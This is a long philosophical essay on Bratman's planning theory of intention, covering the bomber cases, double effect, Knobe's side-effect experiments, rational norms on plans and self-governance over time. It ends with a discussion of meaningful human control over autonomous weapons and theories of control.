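A chapter on expected side effects in Bratman's 1987 book compares two pilots who both want to help win a war by weakening the enemy. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reprints the passage. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children inside and terrorising the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that his bombs will also kill the children in the school next to it. He has worried about this a great deal but concluded that the military gain outweighs it. Terror Bomber intends to kill the children as a means to victory, while Strategic Bomber only expects their deaths as a side effect.

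The difference lies in three roles that Bratman had already given to intentions. A person who intends something looks for means to it, rules out plans that conflict with it, and is guided by it when she acts. Terror Bomber has to work out when the school will be full. If his commanders propose a troop movement that would make the enemy evacuate the children, he has to oppose it or give up his plan. If he learns in the air that the children have moved to another building, he has reason to change course. Strategic Bomber has none of these concerns. He could welcome the evacuation, and he would fly on to the plant whether or not the school was empty.

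*Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a discussion of intention in criminal law, offers a related test, under which an action has at least partly failed if an intended effect does not occur. By that standard, Terror Bomber's mission would fail if the school were empty, whereas Strategic Bomber's could still be a complete success.

Under the doctrine of double effect, this difference could make Strategic Bomber's raid permissible and Terror Bomber's impermissible. Bratman said he was mainly interested in the psychology rather than the moral principle. As Di Nucci notes in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Bratman also did not deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children *intentionally*. He denied only that Strategic Bomber intends to kill them. Anyone who describes double effect as a distinction between intentional and unintentional killing confuses killing intentionally with intending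 to kill.

Di Nucci thinks the example leaves out too much to support the moral doctrine. Bratman allowed that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if that had been his only option, and in that case it is hard to see why he should be judged more favourably. Or suppose that both pilots have the same options and beliefs. Each thinks that killing the children and destroying the plant would both weaken the enemy, and knows that he cannot do one without the other. Di Nucci asks how the same goals and beliefs could produce different intentions. Bratman can answer that people may settle on different plans when their desires and beliefs favour two options equally, like the driver with two good roads to the coast. This answer does not settle whether the difference matters morally. Di Nucci reports that he looked for the supposed moral intuition experimentally and found no evidence of it.

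Other critics doubt that anyone can separate means from side effects so cleanly. Jonathan Bennett argued that even Terror Bomber needs the civilians only to *look* dead. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, replied that Terror Bomber still chose to make them look dead by killing them. Delaney had more difficulty with a case from Mark Johnston, in which the enemy's leaders sit in a fortress where their screens show only whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets. The leaders will surrender if they see that this has happened, so the explosions bring about the surrender and the deaths contribute nothing to it.

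Philippa Foot had suggested that some effects are too close to a person's means for him to claim that he merely foresaw them. Delaney defended a version of this idea but conceded that nobody had made "closeness" precise. Bratman's three roles give a clearer but uncomfortable result in Johnston's case, which is that the bomber does not intend the deaths if he would be content to see the city evacuated first. This is easier to accept for those who, like Bratman, do not expect the psychology of intention to settle what is permissible.

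### Choosing a result without intending it

Strategic Bomber took the children's deaths into account and chose the raid anyway, so he seems to have chosen both to destroy the plant and to kill them. If people intend whatever they choose, he intends their deaths after all. Bratman called this the problem of the "Package Deal".

Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, sets out Bratman's solution. Bratman accepted that a person who deliberates properly chooses among whole scenarios, side effects included. Otherwise she could note each cost of an option, set it aside, and never weigh the costs together. But he denied that she must intend everything in the scenario she chooses. A choice ends deliberation, whereas an intention shapes later thinking and conduct. Bratman added that personal policies can keep a side effect out of an intention. Strategic Bomber, for instance,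 might have a policy of never setting out to kill children.

Rozeboom made two objections. First, a person could avoid ignoring the costs by believing that her action will have them, so the danger of ignoring them does not show that she must choose the whole scenario. Second, if she has no relevant policy, Bratman has not explained why she would intend only part of it. The second objection seems right, because in Bratman's other example, running wears down the runner's shoes, and few runners have a policy against that, yet hardly any of them intend it.

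Rozeboom's own explanation starts earlier, while the person is still deliberating. Suppose a woman is considering whether to ask for the Fourth of July off to watch her son march in a parade. To consider this, she must already have a conditional intention that, if she decides to ask, she will do so *in order to* see the parade. She may notice that her request would also distract her supervisor from her colleagues' poor work, and even be glad of it, but that does not make the distraction her purpose in asking. On this account, side effects can affect her decision without becoming part of what she intends, whether or not she has a policy about them.

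### Responsibility

Bratman offered an explanation of why people can call an action intentional without saying that the person intended it. They classify actions as intentional partly to identify what they may hold one another responsible for. Henry Sidgwick had observed that nobody escapes responsibility for a bad result he foresaw by pleading that he did not desire it. Sidgwick therefore proposed to count all the consequences a person foresees as certain or probable as part of what he intends. Bratman concluded instead that concern with responsibility can explain why people say that the runner wears down her heirloom sneakers intentionally, but that it should not affect what they say she intends.

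Bratman's reason was that statements about what people intend have to explain and predict what they do. Someone who intends to reach the track by nine will normally look for a way to get there. If the runner also intended to wear down her sneakers, she should be looking for ways to do that, and she isn't. A theory that assigned her this intention because she is responsible for the damage would weaken the connection between intending and planning. Bratman's case for treating intentions as distinct states of mind rests on such connections.

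This is mainly a claim about how to build a theory. But Bratman thought he was describing common sense, so it matters whether ordinary speakers make the same distinction.

### The chairman and the environment

In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe tested whether members of the public think someone can bring about a side effect intentionally. Mele had held that it is always wrong to say so, and Knobe cited Bratman for the opposing view. Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories, chosen at random. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company's board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the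 environment. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

Of the people who read the first story, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 per cent of those who read the second said that he helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar difference with 42 other people and a story about a lieutenant who sends a squad up a hill without caring what happens to the soldiers. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77 per cent said that he did this intentionally, compared with 30 per cent when it took them out of the line of fire.

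Mele withdrew his view in response to an earlier version of the paper. The results support Bratman's claim that people can bring about side effects intentionally, but they fit less well with his suggestions about when this happens. Bratman had wondered whether a side effect is intentional only if the person is aware of it and not indifferent to it, and the runner in his example cares about her sneakers. The chairman says he does not care, yet most people judged that he harmed the environment intentionally. He is equally indifferent in both stories, so his state of mind does not obviously explain why the answers differed.

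Knobe suggested that the difference between praise and blame might explain the difference in judgements about intention. On a scale from 0 to 6, readers of the harmful versions gave an average of 4.8 for blame, while readers of the helpful versions gave an average of 1.4 for praise. People who gave more praise or blame were also more likely to call the side effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation alone does not show that this explanation is right, since people may also blame the chairman more because they think he acted intentionally.

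A second paper, *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, tested Bratman's distinction more directly. Knobe divided 63 people into four groups, two for each story. He asked one group in each pair whether the chairman had "intentionally" harmed or helped the environment, and the other whether it was his "intention" to do so. The table gives the share who answered yes.

| Question | Harm | Help |
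| --- | --- | --- |
| Did he do it "intentionally"? | 87% | 20% |
| Was it his "intention"? | 29% | 0% |

Most people thus said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and most denied that he intended to harm it. The Simple View rules out this combination, but Bratman's account allows it. The groups were small, with about sixteen people each. The lower row also suggests that moral judgement may have some influence on what people say about intentions, since about five people attributed an intention to the chairman who did harm and nobody attributed one to the chairman who did good. Bratman could regard those answers as mistakes, but they suggest that ordinary speakers do not separate intention from responsibility as strictly as his theory does.

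*The Knobe Effect*, a review of the later research, sorts the explanations into those that appeal to people's concept of intentional action and those that do not. Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman offered one of the second kind. Saying that the chairman did *not* harm the environment intentionally may suggest that he is not to blame, so people might say "intentionally" only to avoid suggesting this. Knobe responded with a test that leaves out the word "intentionally". Philosophers widely agree that people do things "in order to" achieve a goal only when they do them intentionally, and it sounds wrong to say that a man tripped in order to get a beer. Knobe asked 77 people how it sounded to say that the chairman harmed, or helped, the environment in order to increase profits. The average rating, on a scale from −3 to +3, was +0.6 for harming and −1 for helping. This counts against the idea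 that the whole effect comes from avoiding a misleading remark, though +0.6 is only slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

### What the concept of intentional action is for

Kelley (2026), in *The Normative Function of Intentional Action*, offers an explanation of the first kind. Someone sitting outside a café on a busy street sees far more than she could evaluate, such as people walking, a dog barking and somebody tripping. To judge directly which of these things deserve evaluation, she would need to know their consequences and social meaning, which she often learns much later or never. Kelley argues that people use the concept of intentional action as a *proxy*, an easily recognised sign that something is worth evaluating. Intentional actions are under a person's conscious control, so praise and blame can change them, and they reveal something about the person. The proxy is imperfect.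 If someone leaves his shoelaces untied and falls downstairs onto another person, he has not fallen intentionally, but his fall deserves attention.

People usually apply the concept of intentional action without knowing much about the moral context. Readers of Knobe's stories get that context without effort. The stories also describe a chairman who has moderate control over the side effect, because he knows about it and decides to bring it about but does not aim at it. Kelley argues that in such a case, the moral information can reduce the control people require before they call an action intentional. It cannot make up for having no control of the relevant kind. For example, forgetting a partner's birthday clearly matters, but people still consider it unintentional.

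Kelley and Bratman thus agree that a practical interest in judging people shapes what counts as intentional. Kelley includes every kind of evaluation, not only judgments of responsibility, and specifies where the influence operates. As Bratman wanted, this influence does not extend to what counts as intending, since Kelley accepts that the chairman does not intend the harm.

However, the account is too flexible. To explain why harm has a stronger effect than help, Kelley has to add that bad actions have a greater claim on people's attention than good ones. But Kelley also cites two studies from 2017, one by Cory Clark and colleagues and one by Erin Robbins and colleagues, as showing that people in certain cultures more readily call the good side effect intentional. Kelley suggests that these cultures may prioritize praise. That is possible, but unless researchers measure a culture's priorities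 separately, the theory can accommodate either result after the fact. Kelley presents the explanation as a sketch and says that the empirical case for it is far from complete.

If Kelley is right, Bratman's placeholder may be harder to replace than Bratman expected. Kelley points out that philosophers keep finding whole classes of counterexamples to any precise condition they propose as necessary for intentional action. One person drinks a beer as part of a long-standing plan, another from habit and a third to calm her nerves, and all three may do it intentionally. Such counterexamples are to be expected if, as Kelley argues, people relax their usual criteria when an action plainly matters. A theory could still list sufficient conditions, such as Bratman's four for hitting a target, but the list might never be complete.

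## After 1987: plans, their norms and what they add to agency

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans and explained them by the part such plans play in a person's later reasoning. With this *planning theory* of intention, he could say what intending is without a complete list of conditions for intentional action.

### A flight home on Sunday

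The trip Bratman used in 1992 to explain the purpose of distal intentions also shows how a plan is structured. He is staying in a hotel and intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. His plan is *partial* because he has not yet decided when to leave the hotel or how to reach the airport. It is also *hierarchical* because he will choose how to reach the airport in order to catch the flight, and he can revise that choice while still intending to fly.

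Since he intends to fly and can't do so from the hotel, he now has to work out how to get to the airport. This problem determines which options are relevant. He can consider a taxi, a bus or the hotel's limousine, but a visit to a museum wouldn't help solve it, however much he would enjoy it.

Suppose a man is choosing between a limousine, a taxi and a bus. The limousine leaves in the afternoon, when he plans to meet an old friend. That plan rules out the limousine, so he does not weigh its comfort against the price of a taxi. Bratman called this role of existing plans a *filter of admissibility*. A taxi or a bus after the meeting would fit with his other plans, so he compares those two for speed, convenience and cost. He still chooses between them on the basis of his ordinary desires and beliefs, but only within the framework set by his earlier decisions.

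Suppose a man decides to take a taxi to the airport at six. Until then he will normally not reconsider the decision, and when he sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one. If he kept asking himself whether to fly at all, he could not sensibly plan his afternoon around the flight, and his wife could not rely on him to arrive. Bratman regarded this resistance to reconsideration as part of what makes a mental state an intention.

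### Consistency, coherence and stability

Each of these roles goes with a norm. *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a summary of his later essays on the subject, lists consistency, agglomerativity, means-end coherence and stability over time. Bratman had already relied on the first two in the video games example. Consistency is what he called strong consistency there, and agglomerativity requires that a person be able to combine the things she intends into one larger intention.

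*Means-end coherence* requires a person to fill in her plans in time. She violates it if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. Because the norm applies only to means she believes she must intend now, the traveller can intend on Wednesday to fly on Sunday without having chosen a ride to the airport. His plan is incoherent if, at the last moment he could leave and still catch the plane, he intends to catch it but hasn't settled on a way to get there.

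Stability is harder to state, because people should sometimes change their minds. Bratman distinguished three ways new information can bear on a plan. If the traveller learns that the airport will be shut on Sunday, he has to reconsider, because he can't rationally intend to do what he believes he cannot do. If he learns of a further reason to fly on Sunday, he need not reconsider. The difficult cases lie between these two. Bratman imagined someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them, or who hears on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby. Bratman called such news a "prima facie trigger" of reconsideration.

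Davidson had compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems desirable given what the person now knows. This suggests that nothing favours keeping the intention once that knowledge has changed. Bratman objected that reconsidering takes time and may force the person to revise other plans, since she has usually adjusted them to fit this one. A better plan may not be worth the trouble of working out. It can therefore be reasonable for her to carry out an intention that she would reasonably have dropped if she had reconsidered it.

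People rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider, since they would get hopelessly tangled up if they did. They rely on habits, which Bratman judged by their long-run effects. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a woman gets twenty minor pieces of news in a month that might bear on her plans, and would need ten minutes to think each one over. Three would each lead her to a change that saves half an hour. If she reconsiders every time, she spends 200 minutes to save 90. She does better with a habit of ignoring such news, though she misses three changes that would each have been worth making. Steady habits also help with coordination. People are readier to arrange lunch with a friend who keeps her appointments, and somebody starting a book can more easily justify the early sacrifices if she knows she tends to finish things.

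J. J. C. Smart had raised a well-known objection to moral theories with this structure. If a person follows a rule only because following it generally has good results, it looks like superstition to follow it when she can see that breaking it would be better. Similarly, the woman might realise that this is one of the three occasions on which ten minutes' thought would save her half an hour. Bratman replied that she then has to reconsider, unless she has some special reason to distrust her judgement. Her habits settle only the cases where the best choice is not obvious. He thought the designer of a planning machine could do without this exception, because the designer chooses the machine's habits but does not have to live by them.

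The exception is sensible, but people often want their resolutions to hold in exactly the moments when abandoning them seems obviously best. Bratman returned to this problem much later, in his work on self-governance.

### Choosing between equals

The clearest example of what a plan adds to desires and beliefs is a driver with two equally good roads to the coast. Once she settles on the inland road, she can decide where to stop for petrol and tell a friend where to meet her, even though the roads themselves have not changed.

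Ties between equally good options are a problem for Davidson's later theory, on which an intention is an all-out judgement of desirability. Weakening the judgement to one that the chosen option is no worse than the other doesn't help, because a driver choosing between two equally good roads would judge this of both and so intend to take both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eugene Chislenko has defended Davidson by suggesting that a person in this position can drift until one option stands out. For example, a donkey that drifts slightly nearer to one of two equal bales of hay then has a reason to eat that one.

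Drifting works only if a small advantage is enough to break the tie, and often it isn't. Somebody torn between becoming a lawyer and a musician will probably still be torn if the law firm offers a slightly higher salary. They can go on comparing the options indefinitely, and have to decide without having judged either one better.

Does the decision itself then give her a new reason? In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005), a philosopher of law and practical reason, discussed a similar choice among three films, two of them equally good and the third worth seeing but not as good. He pointed out that somebody who buys a ticket for one of the two better films has a better reason to see that one, because she now has a ticket. It is much less clear that she had a better reason as soon as she made up her mind.

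### Why keep to the norms if the plan was a bad one?

If deciding to do something created a reason to do it, bad decisions would create reasons too. Raz observed that a would-be murderer cannot give himself a reason to poison his victim by making the killing his goal. The problem also arises for harmless plans. Suppose the traveller has slightly better reasons to fly home on Saturday but foolishly decides on Sunday. If his decision counted as a further reason for Sunday, it might outweigh the difference, and the foolish decision would become wise merely because he had made it. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* cites a discussion of this *bootstrapping* problem in a 1981 paper by Bratman.

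Treating an intention as one reason among many also creates the opposite problem, because other considerations could then outweigh it. But a traveller who still intends to fly, knows he must now arrange a ride, and doesn't arrange one has made a mistake, whatever else he takes into account. The view therefore gives bad plans too much support and makes the demand for means-end coherence too weak.

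In 1987 Bratman defended the norms of consistency, coherence and stability on pragmatic grounds: reasoning in accordance with them helps people get more of what they rationally want in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma for this defence. If the benefits of the general practice give a person a reason to follow it on each occasion, bootstrapping returns, because she has a reason to take the means to a foolish end. If the benefits do not carry over to particular occasions, the theory recommends a habit of reasoning badly because the habit usually turns out well.

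Bratman later adopted John Broome's idea that these norms have *wide scope*. On this reading, means-end coherence forbids the murderer from intending to kill and believing that he must intend to buy poison to do so, while not intending to buy it. He can comply by giving up the murder, which he should do anyway, so his intention to kill doesn't by itself require him to buy poison. This blocks bootstrapping, at least for means-end coherence, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the forbidden combination.

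### The view that there are only reasons

In *Why Be Rational?*, Kolodny (2005) denied that there are any general reasons to comply with requirements of rationality. He argued that, contrary to Broome, some of these requirements do not have wide scope, so a general reason to comply would bring bootstrapping back. It is also unclear what such a reason could be, and people do not usually treat the requirements as reasons. In his view, people feel pressure to comply because of their beliefs about reasons. The traveller, for example, feels he must find a taxi because he believes he has good reason to fly. Someone who knows the flight is a mistake can understand why the traveller feels this without thinking he has any reason to look for a taxi.

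Raz argued, about means and ends in particular, that people have reason to facilitate anything worthwhile that they have an undefeated reason to do, whether or not they have made it one of their ends. His example is Annabel, a mother who cares only about her career and has not made feeding her two-year-old one of her ends. She plainly has a reason to feed the child, and it would be strange to deny that she also has a reason to buy food. On this view, the reason for the means comes from the value of the end, and intending the end adds nothing to that reason.

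Raz nevertheless accepted that a person's ends affect what it is rational for her to do, but he denied that failing to take the means to them is a distinctive kind of irrationality. *Instrumental Rationality* (2007), a philosophy blog post, quotes one of his illustrations. A teacher who believes that he ought to care about teaching well, but does not care, shows weakness in adopting ends. If he does care, and believes that good teaching requires detailed comments on essays, but never writes any, he also shows weakness. Wallace's reply, *Comment on Raz* (2005), reports that Raz recognises certain "virtues of agency", habits of mind that generally help people achieve their aims. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* describes Raz's objections as special cases of Kolodny's wider doubts about coherence.

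Kolodny's account fits the driver at the fork less well than it fits the traveller. The driver never believes that she has more reason to take the inland road. Yet once she has chosen it, she feels she must find out where the petrol stations are on that road, but not on the coast road. Raz's account can explain more of her case. He held that people have reason to carry out any one of several equally good plans, but only one, and that they have reason to take the steps within a plan only if they have adopted it and are pursuing it. On this view, adopting a plan affects what a person has reason to do. This concedes part of what Bratman wanted, though adopting a worthless plan still does not give a person a reason to carry it out.

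### Norms on belief

Gilbert Harman, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya, among others, have explained at least some of the norms on intention as norms on belief. In a review of Velleman's work, Bratman gave the name *cognitivism about practical reason* to the view that intention is a kind of belief and practical reasoning a kind of theoretical reasoning. A more modest version is only that some requirements on intention come from requirements on belief.

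Besides consistency, these philosophers have tried to explain means-end coherence. For the traveller, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. He intends to fly on Sunday, so he believes that he will fly on Sunday.
2. He believes that he will fly only if he takes a taxi.
3. He does not intend to take a taxi, and does not believe that he will.
4. He therefore fails to believe something that plainly follows from his other beliefs and that matters to what he is doing.

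If this argument works, it applies even to someone planning a murder. Inconsistent or incomplete beliefs about what he will do are a fault in his reasoning even if he has no reason to do it, so no bootstrapping occurs.

The first step depends on the claim that intending requires believing, and Bratman's example of the forgetful cyclist casts doubt on that claim. The 2014 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry noted a further difficulty at the end of the argument. A defender has to explain why the traveller must repair the fault by forming an *intention* to take a taxi. A belief that he will take one would fill the gap in his beliefs just as well, but if he believed this without intending it, he would still have failed to settle on a ride.

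Velleman's more ambitious theory holds that people have a general desire to know what they are doing, which leads them to do what they expect themselves to do. On this view, an intention is an expectation that makes itself true in this way. Bratman objected that people also expect to trip over a step or mispronounce a word, and this expectation gives them no motive to do so. Davidson had already made a more basic objection to identifying intentions with beliefs, which is that the reasons for intending to go for a run are usually quite different from the evidence that one will.

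### Governing oneself over time

Bratman came to think that the practical benefits of the norms do not fully explain their force, as he acknowledges in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*. His later explanation appeals to *self-governance*, which he values for its own sake as well as for its results. A person governs herself at a given time if her practical standpoint guides what she does. Her standpoint includes what she cares about as well as her plans and general policies, and it has to be coherent enough to make clear where she stands. Someone who intends both to be on a plane on Sunday evening and to spend that evening at her hotel has no clear position on how to spend the evening.

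Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, asked what more it takes to govern oneself over a longer period. Successful self-management is not always enough. Ulysses gets past the sirens by having himself tied to the mast, but he is not governing himself while they sing. Bratman therefore required self-governance at each of the relevant times and the right connections between them.

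Bratman illustrated these connections with a young man described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who must either stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French. The young man cannot compare the two values at stake. Suppose he decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each decision reflects something he cares about, so he may govern himself both times. But by "shuffling" from one to the other, he breaks the continuity that a plan would have given his conduct. Bratman held that the young man governs himself over time less than he would have by staying. Bratman did not hold that people must never abandon a project.

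Bratman once argued, in effect, that this continuity matters because intentions have the function of settling things. He admitted that the argument was inconclusive, since intentions may have to settle things only while a person believes that the balance of reasons strongly favours the plan. He then turned to an analogy with shared activity, which his theory of shared intention explains. A person who carries out her earlier plan acts "together" with her earlier self, roughly as two people do when each relies on the other's intention and fits her own part to it. The analogy is only partial because she can't influence her past self, but the later builders of a cathedral that takes generations to finish can't influence the earlier builders either.

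Temptation is harder to explain. In the morning, a woman resolves to have only one drink at that night's party. She knows that once she is there she will think it better to drink a lot, and that she would regret it afterwards. If she keeps her resolution, she acts against her judgement at the time. If she breaks it, she loses the continuity of her plan. She seems unable to fully govern herself either way, yet willpower of this sort looks like a central example of self-governance.

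Bratman's solution is that such a person also cares about governing her own life over time. If this matters enough to her relative to her other concerns, it affects her standpoint at the party, and she can then judge that stopping at one glass is better after all. Bratman rejected two simpler explanations. One is that she just values steadfastness, but that looks like a mere liking for mental tidiness. The other is that she wants her earlier efforts not to have been in vain, but often her only effort was making the resolution.

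This solution could also justify keeping resolutions that Bratman thinks should be abandoned. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers a large reward for intending to drink a toxin that will make the drinker ill. The reward depends only on the intention and is paid before the time comes to drink. Edward McClennen argued that a rational person would form the intention and then carry it out, since a policy of keeping such resolutions would earn her the money. Bratman replied in 1992 that when the time came to drink, doing so would obviously be pointless. But if the woman at the party can keep her resolution because she cares about continuity, it is unclear why the toxin drinker should not do the same.

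Bratman answers that plans extend to the time when a person looks back on them. The woman who stops at one glass will be glad that she did, while the person who drinks the toxin will regret it. Drinking the toxin would therefore put the drinker at odds with her later self. This gives the intuitively right result in both cases, but Bratman assumes these reactions instead of deriving them from his theory. Someone who takes great pride in keeping her word to herself might not regret drinking the toxin, and Bratman would then have to allow that drinking it could be self-governed.

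The appeal to self-governance answers the question about bad plans better than the pragmatic appeal does. Together with a wide-scope reading of the norms, it explains why the murderer's incoherence is a fault without giving him a reason to buy poison, since he can restore a coherent standpoint by dropping the plan. It applies less clearly to somebody who does not care whether she governs her own life. Kolodny could say that the norms have no authority over such a person. Bratman's 2017 argument is only a limited reply, because it describes what self-governance involves without showing that everyone has reason to want it.

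### Agents with and without plans

Bratman's work distinguishes several degrees of agency. The simplest agents he considers have purposes but no plans. They act on what they want and their beliefs about how to get it, and Bratman granted that they could act intentionally. A hungry animal that returns to where it last found food might be an example. Such an agent may do well in the present, but it can't decide on Wednesday what it will do on Sunday and arrange the days between accordingly.

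Bratman (2016) held that planning contributes to people's lives both as a means to things they value and as a part of those things. A review of Bratman's essay collection *Structures of Agency* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* connects this with John Locke's account of personal identity. On accounts like Locke's, someone remains the same person over time partly because of psychological connections between earlier and later states, and plans supply many of these connections.

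A planning agent is not necessarily self-governing. Ulysses plans carefully, but he does so to prevent himself from making the decision later. Self-governance also requires a person's actions to express a coherent standpoint of her own.

If creatures without plans can act intentionally, then plans can't be what all intentional action has in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a basic objection to Bratman's theory, which was supposed to explain how intending is related to acting intentionally. Bratman can reply that he has explained a kind of agency that matters greatly to human beings, even if other kinds exist, but his critics want an account that covers them all.

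### Intending as already being under way

Michael Thompson looks for this unity in action itself. People often explain an action by a larger one still in progress, as when they say that someone is breaking eggs because she is making an omelette. Thompson holds that someone who intends to make an omelette is already on the way to making one, though the progress may be so slight that it would be odd to mention it. If he is right, the same kind of explanation covers both what people are doing and what they intend to do.

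This view has trouble with mistakes, as well as with conditional intentions and plans that require no steps. Suppose a man intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turning. He can no longer be making progress toward doing that. To explain what he is trying to do, we seem to need to mention a state of mind whose aim his actions have failed to match.

Yair Levy's *Disjunctivism about Intending* added a case against Will Small's development of Thompson's view. Small proposed that a person who intends a future action must at least know how she *can* do it, so that the order of means and ends already exists in her thought. Levy intends to go on sabbatical abroad in three years. He knows that colleagues have managed it, but he has no idea what arrangements it requires and may put off finding out. He still seems to intend to go. The case fits Bratman's theory well because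 it is an extreme example of a partial plan.

But Levy also rejected Bratman's account of what happens when people act. One of his examples is the woman who catches an unexpected ball. If reaching out fails, she typically won't look for another means, whereas someone carrying out a plan would. Bratman had suggested that such a person may be acting on a general policy of protecting herself from flying objects. Levy answered that she could hardly have had this policy the first time she caught one.

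Levy therefore explains intention in terms of intentional action. On this account, a woman who gathers wood with the intention of making a fire is either making one intentionally, which is why she is gathering wood, or botching it. The two cases share no state of intending. Levy models this account on a theory of perception that treats seeing a cup and hallucinating one as different kinds of experience, even if the person can't tell them apart.

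The natural objection is that a person whose arm has been paralysed without her knowledge may feel, with her eyes covered, exactly as if she were raising it, so it seems she must be in the same state of mind as someone who succeeds. Levy replied that this case is too artificial to support a general theory. Normally, someone who is failing notices and tries again, changes her method or gives up, whereas someone who is succeeding does none of this. A defender of Bratman can reply that both people have the same dispositions, but their circumstances bring out different ones.

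Levy thought this defence loses some explanatory power. If a chief executive is interviewing job candidates, the fact that she is expanding the business explains this better than the fact that she intends to, because an executive whose expansion had stalled might still intend it but put off hiring. The example shows that successful action can explain things that intention alone does not, but the successful executive may still have the intention. "She is expanding the business" may be the better explanation because it reports her intention and adds that things are going as she intended.

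Levy accepted that distal intentions may be plan-like states, but suggested that such a state ends when the time comes to act, because the plan then has no role left. This fits catching a ball better than building a squirrel house, which is Davidson's example. A builder with half the walls up still has to choose materials for the roof and turn down other work, so his plan is still guiding him. Levy's argument also has little bearing on the dispute over the norms, since that dispute concerns the intentions about the future that he allows.

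Philosophers have mostly taken human intentional action as their model of agency. In *Agency*, Elisabeth Pacherie (2026) argues that this makes it hard to say anything positive about more elementary forms. She therefore starts with simpler behaviour and asks what minimal conditions it must meet to count as agency, before going on to conscious agency and joint action. Bratman's agents without plans illustrate her complaint, because he describes them mainly by what they lack. Her approach allows the planning theory to serve as an account of one sophisticated form of agency, but implies that a general account has to start elsewhere.

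## 2018: two conditions for human control of a machine

Suppose an operator's whole job is to press a button when a light comes on, and each press launches a missile. She causes the launch, but she knows nothing about the target and can only press or not press. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, took the button and the light from the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, and concluded that being "in the loop" does not put a person in control. We can use a theory of intention to determine whether she presses the button intentionally, but not yet to determine what else she would need in order to control what the missile does.

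### Weapons and responsibility gaps

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, writes that Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 coined it when he called on the British government to regulate such weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with making human control over individual attacks central to the discussion. The idea became popular with governments before anyone had worked out what it required. The United Nations group of experts on these weapons has since changed its wording to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood attributes the change to some states finding the older phrase too political. Writers on medicine and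 automated cars have also adopted the older phrase.

Critics of autonomous weapons feared that machines would fail to tell civilians from combatants, and some held that no machine should have power over life and death. They also feared a *responsibility gap*, which Veluwenkamp (2022) describes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The usual explanation is that nobody could control the machine or foresee its behavior well enough to deserve blame for the harm. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that this gap makes autonomous weapons impermissible, because humanitarian law requires that somebody be justly answerable for deaths in war.

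Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility rather than to responsibility gaps. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". But designers need an account of control either way. Veluwenkamp points out that even if somebody is always responsible, it matters that the right person has the control that responsibility requires.

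### Control as reliable success

In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) holds that a person has control over her behaviour when it repeatedly and flexibly matches her plan for it. The plan must be in a mental state that sets a goal and moves her toward it, and what the plan specifies must be part of what moves her. Intentions are the obvious example of such a state, though Shepherd also allows for urges and other states.

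A single success proves little. Shepherd imagines Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings hard and hits one. His intention caused exactly what he intended, but if the pitch had been slightly faster or an inch higher, he would probably have missed. Shepherd therefore measures control by a rate of success:

- Choose a goal G and a set of circumstances C.
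- In every case in C, a plan that includes G must help to cause what the person does.
- The person's degree of control with respect to G in C is the proportion of cases in which she achieves G.

If Bill aims at the bullseye in 100 cases and hits it in 11, his control over hitting it is 0.11. If he lands within an inch of it in 46 cases, his control over getting that close is 0.46. The set of cases has to be large enough that adding more would hardly change the result, and it has to vary the things that matter, such as fatigue or distraction. Shepherd doesn't think any one set is right for every purpose. Bill might score well in his own pub and badly elsewhere, and averaging the two scores would hide the reason for the difference.

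### Control as responsiveness to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a different account in their 1998 book on moral responsibility. A person has *guidance control* over an action if the process that leads to it is "moderately reason-responsive" and is her own. To be reason-responsive, the process must enable her to recognise strong reasons for acting otherwise, and lead her to act on them, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Recognising such reasons is not enough. A person with agoraphobia, for example, may see that she ought to go into the street to help someone and still be unable to go.

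These claims about other circumstances describe the process that actually operates, and don't imply that the person could have brought them about. A process is her *own* if she has taken responsibility for it, which involves seeing that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for those effects. Her evidence must also support these views. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the result. Brainwashing, by contrast, may leave a person with a process that responds to reasons but that she has good grounds to disown.

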